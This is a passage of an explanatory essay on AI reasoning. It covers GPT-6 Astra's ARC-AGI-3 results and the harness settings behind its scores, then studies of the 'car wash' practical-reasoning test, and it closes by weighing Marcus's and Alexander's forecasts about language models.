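ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An AI system has to explore each game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

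ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before these results, an observer could easily have concluded that language models could not learn new games.

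Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is therefore between 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, though it didn't all come at once, since Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% in July, according to ARC Prize.

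The harness also explains some of the earlier failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first of six levels on the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation as it grew. Its earlier failure was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't work out the rules. But GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the official harness, and the harness can't explain that difference, except that Astra may be better at choosing which notes to keep.

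ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn the rules of many small games it has not seen. It is weaker evidence of how well Astra would do on tasks without levels or a fixed set of actions, especially if OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the result a "meaningful step change". TNW reports that ARC Prize also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). These statements are consistent, because a system can get much better at learning games without being able to do everything people do.

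### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a simple question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, found that only 11 of 53 models chose driving when asked once, and five did so ten times out of ten. Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, ran the test and also put the question to 10,000 people, 71.5% of whom chose driving.

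The models did not improve steadily from one version to the next. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong. This is the backsliding Davis had warned about, although the test used each provider's default settings, which may have given the models different amounts of working space. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model, was always right. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, a mistake as senseless as the ones nost expected larger models to keep making.

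A model can also give the right answer without noticing the problem. In the single test, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because it calculated that walking pollutes more once food production is included. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on pairs of questions. A hidden requirement decides the answer to the first question, and a small change removes that requirement in the second, for example by having the person visit the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has noticed the requirement should change its answer, but one that always recommends driving will not.

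Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs about many everyday situations and had people check them. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the action the requirement called for, such as driving.

| Respondent | With the requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

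Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the first kind of question but ranked fourth when both kinds counted. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters mostly agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, so the best models handle most hidden requirements well. They did much worse when something had to be physically present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

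The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose parameters are public. Six preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that treated the car as essential would have preferred driving at every distance. In these models, the need to bring the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance could outweigh.

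A different prompt can bring out the right answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the car wash question from 0% to 85% by asking it to set out the situation, task, action and result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions produced 100% success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a short prompt, but between 0% and 30% inside a long prompt of the kind used in a commercial product. The successful answers to the short prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it.

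Better accuracy on the original question may not mean better judgement. Li and colleagues tried three prompts of this kind on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling when a hidden requirement applied. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy when there was a hidden requirement and made it more likely to act on one that wasn't there.

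Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested slightly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,145 requests involving plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it recognised the problem and refused to go along with the plan only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had revised the requests until a strong model failed them, and they warn that the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Revising the requests this way is the same kind of selection as Marcus and Davis's pre-testing, but with an explicit procedure.

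Some of these failures were not due to missing knowledge. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but went ahead anyway in 44.0% of its answers. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant fact without the rest of the task, the models often answered correctly. But the researchers tested cases in which the model had already recognised the problem, so the result doesn't show what models know when they never mention the problem.

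These studies show that leading models still made such mistakes in mid-2026, but none tested GPT-6 Astra or any other model released in September. The newest models may answer the original car wash question correctly because it has been public since February. A better test would be a new pair of questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a garage for new tyres and whether to walk or drive there to pay a bill.

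### Which predictions fared well

Alexander's forecast did well on single questions and prompts. GPT-4 answered the 15 questions from his essay, and GPT-4o drew the five pictures. But it took three years before a model could draw the pictures, and GPT-5's successors did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question, so a user can't count on the next release to fix a particular mistake.

Marcus's forecast was more accurate for whole categories of task, because people kept finding new failures in physical and practical reasoning. But this forecast was easy to get right, since physical reasoning covers so many questions that a model could answer 99.9% of them correctly and critics could still find plenty of failures. Marcus allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that models can also improve quickly across a whole set of related tasks that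 nearly all models had failed.

A forecast about how often models fail would be more informative. Alexander made one later in 2022, when he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as an example of this standard. He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. Judging this forecast fairly would require giving children and models new questions not chosen for being hard for either.

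Neither side has won the argument about understanding, partly because they never agreed on what would settle it. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that human-level AI will need a fundamentally new approach at 90%, and the chance that it will need to manipulate symbols, as traditional computer programs do, at 80%. Alexander put them at 60% and 34%. Marcus would count a larger system as a new approach if it combined a language model with a memory for storing and retrieving statements.

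GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 could support either Marcus's view or Alexander's. According to ARC Prize, the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it developed itself, and the standard harness let it keep notes. Marcus could say that it succeeded by using symbols and an external memory. Alexander had forecast only that people would not need to add a symbolic system deliberately, so he could reply that nobody built the rules or the shorthand into the model.

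Marcus also promised to admit he was wrong if a larger but otherwise identical version of GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Developers have since changed how they train models and given them tools and working space, so a newer model that passed this test would not meet his condition, because it would differ from GPT-3 in more than size.
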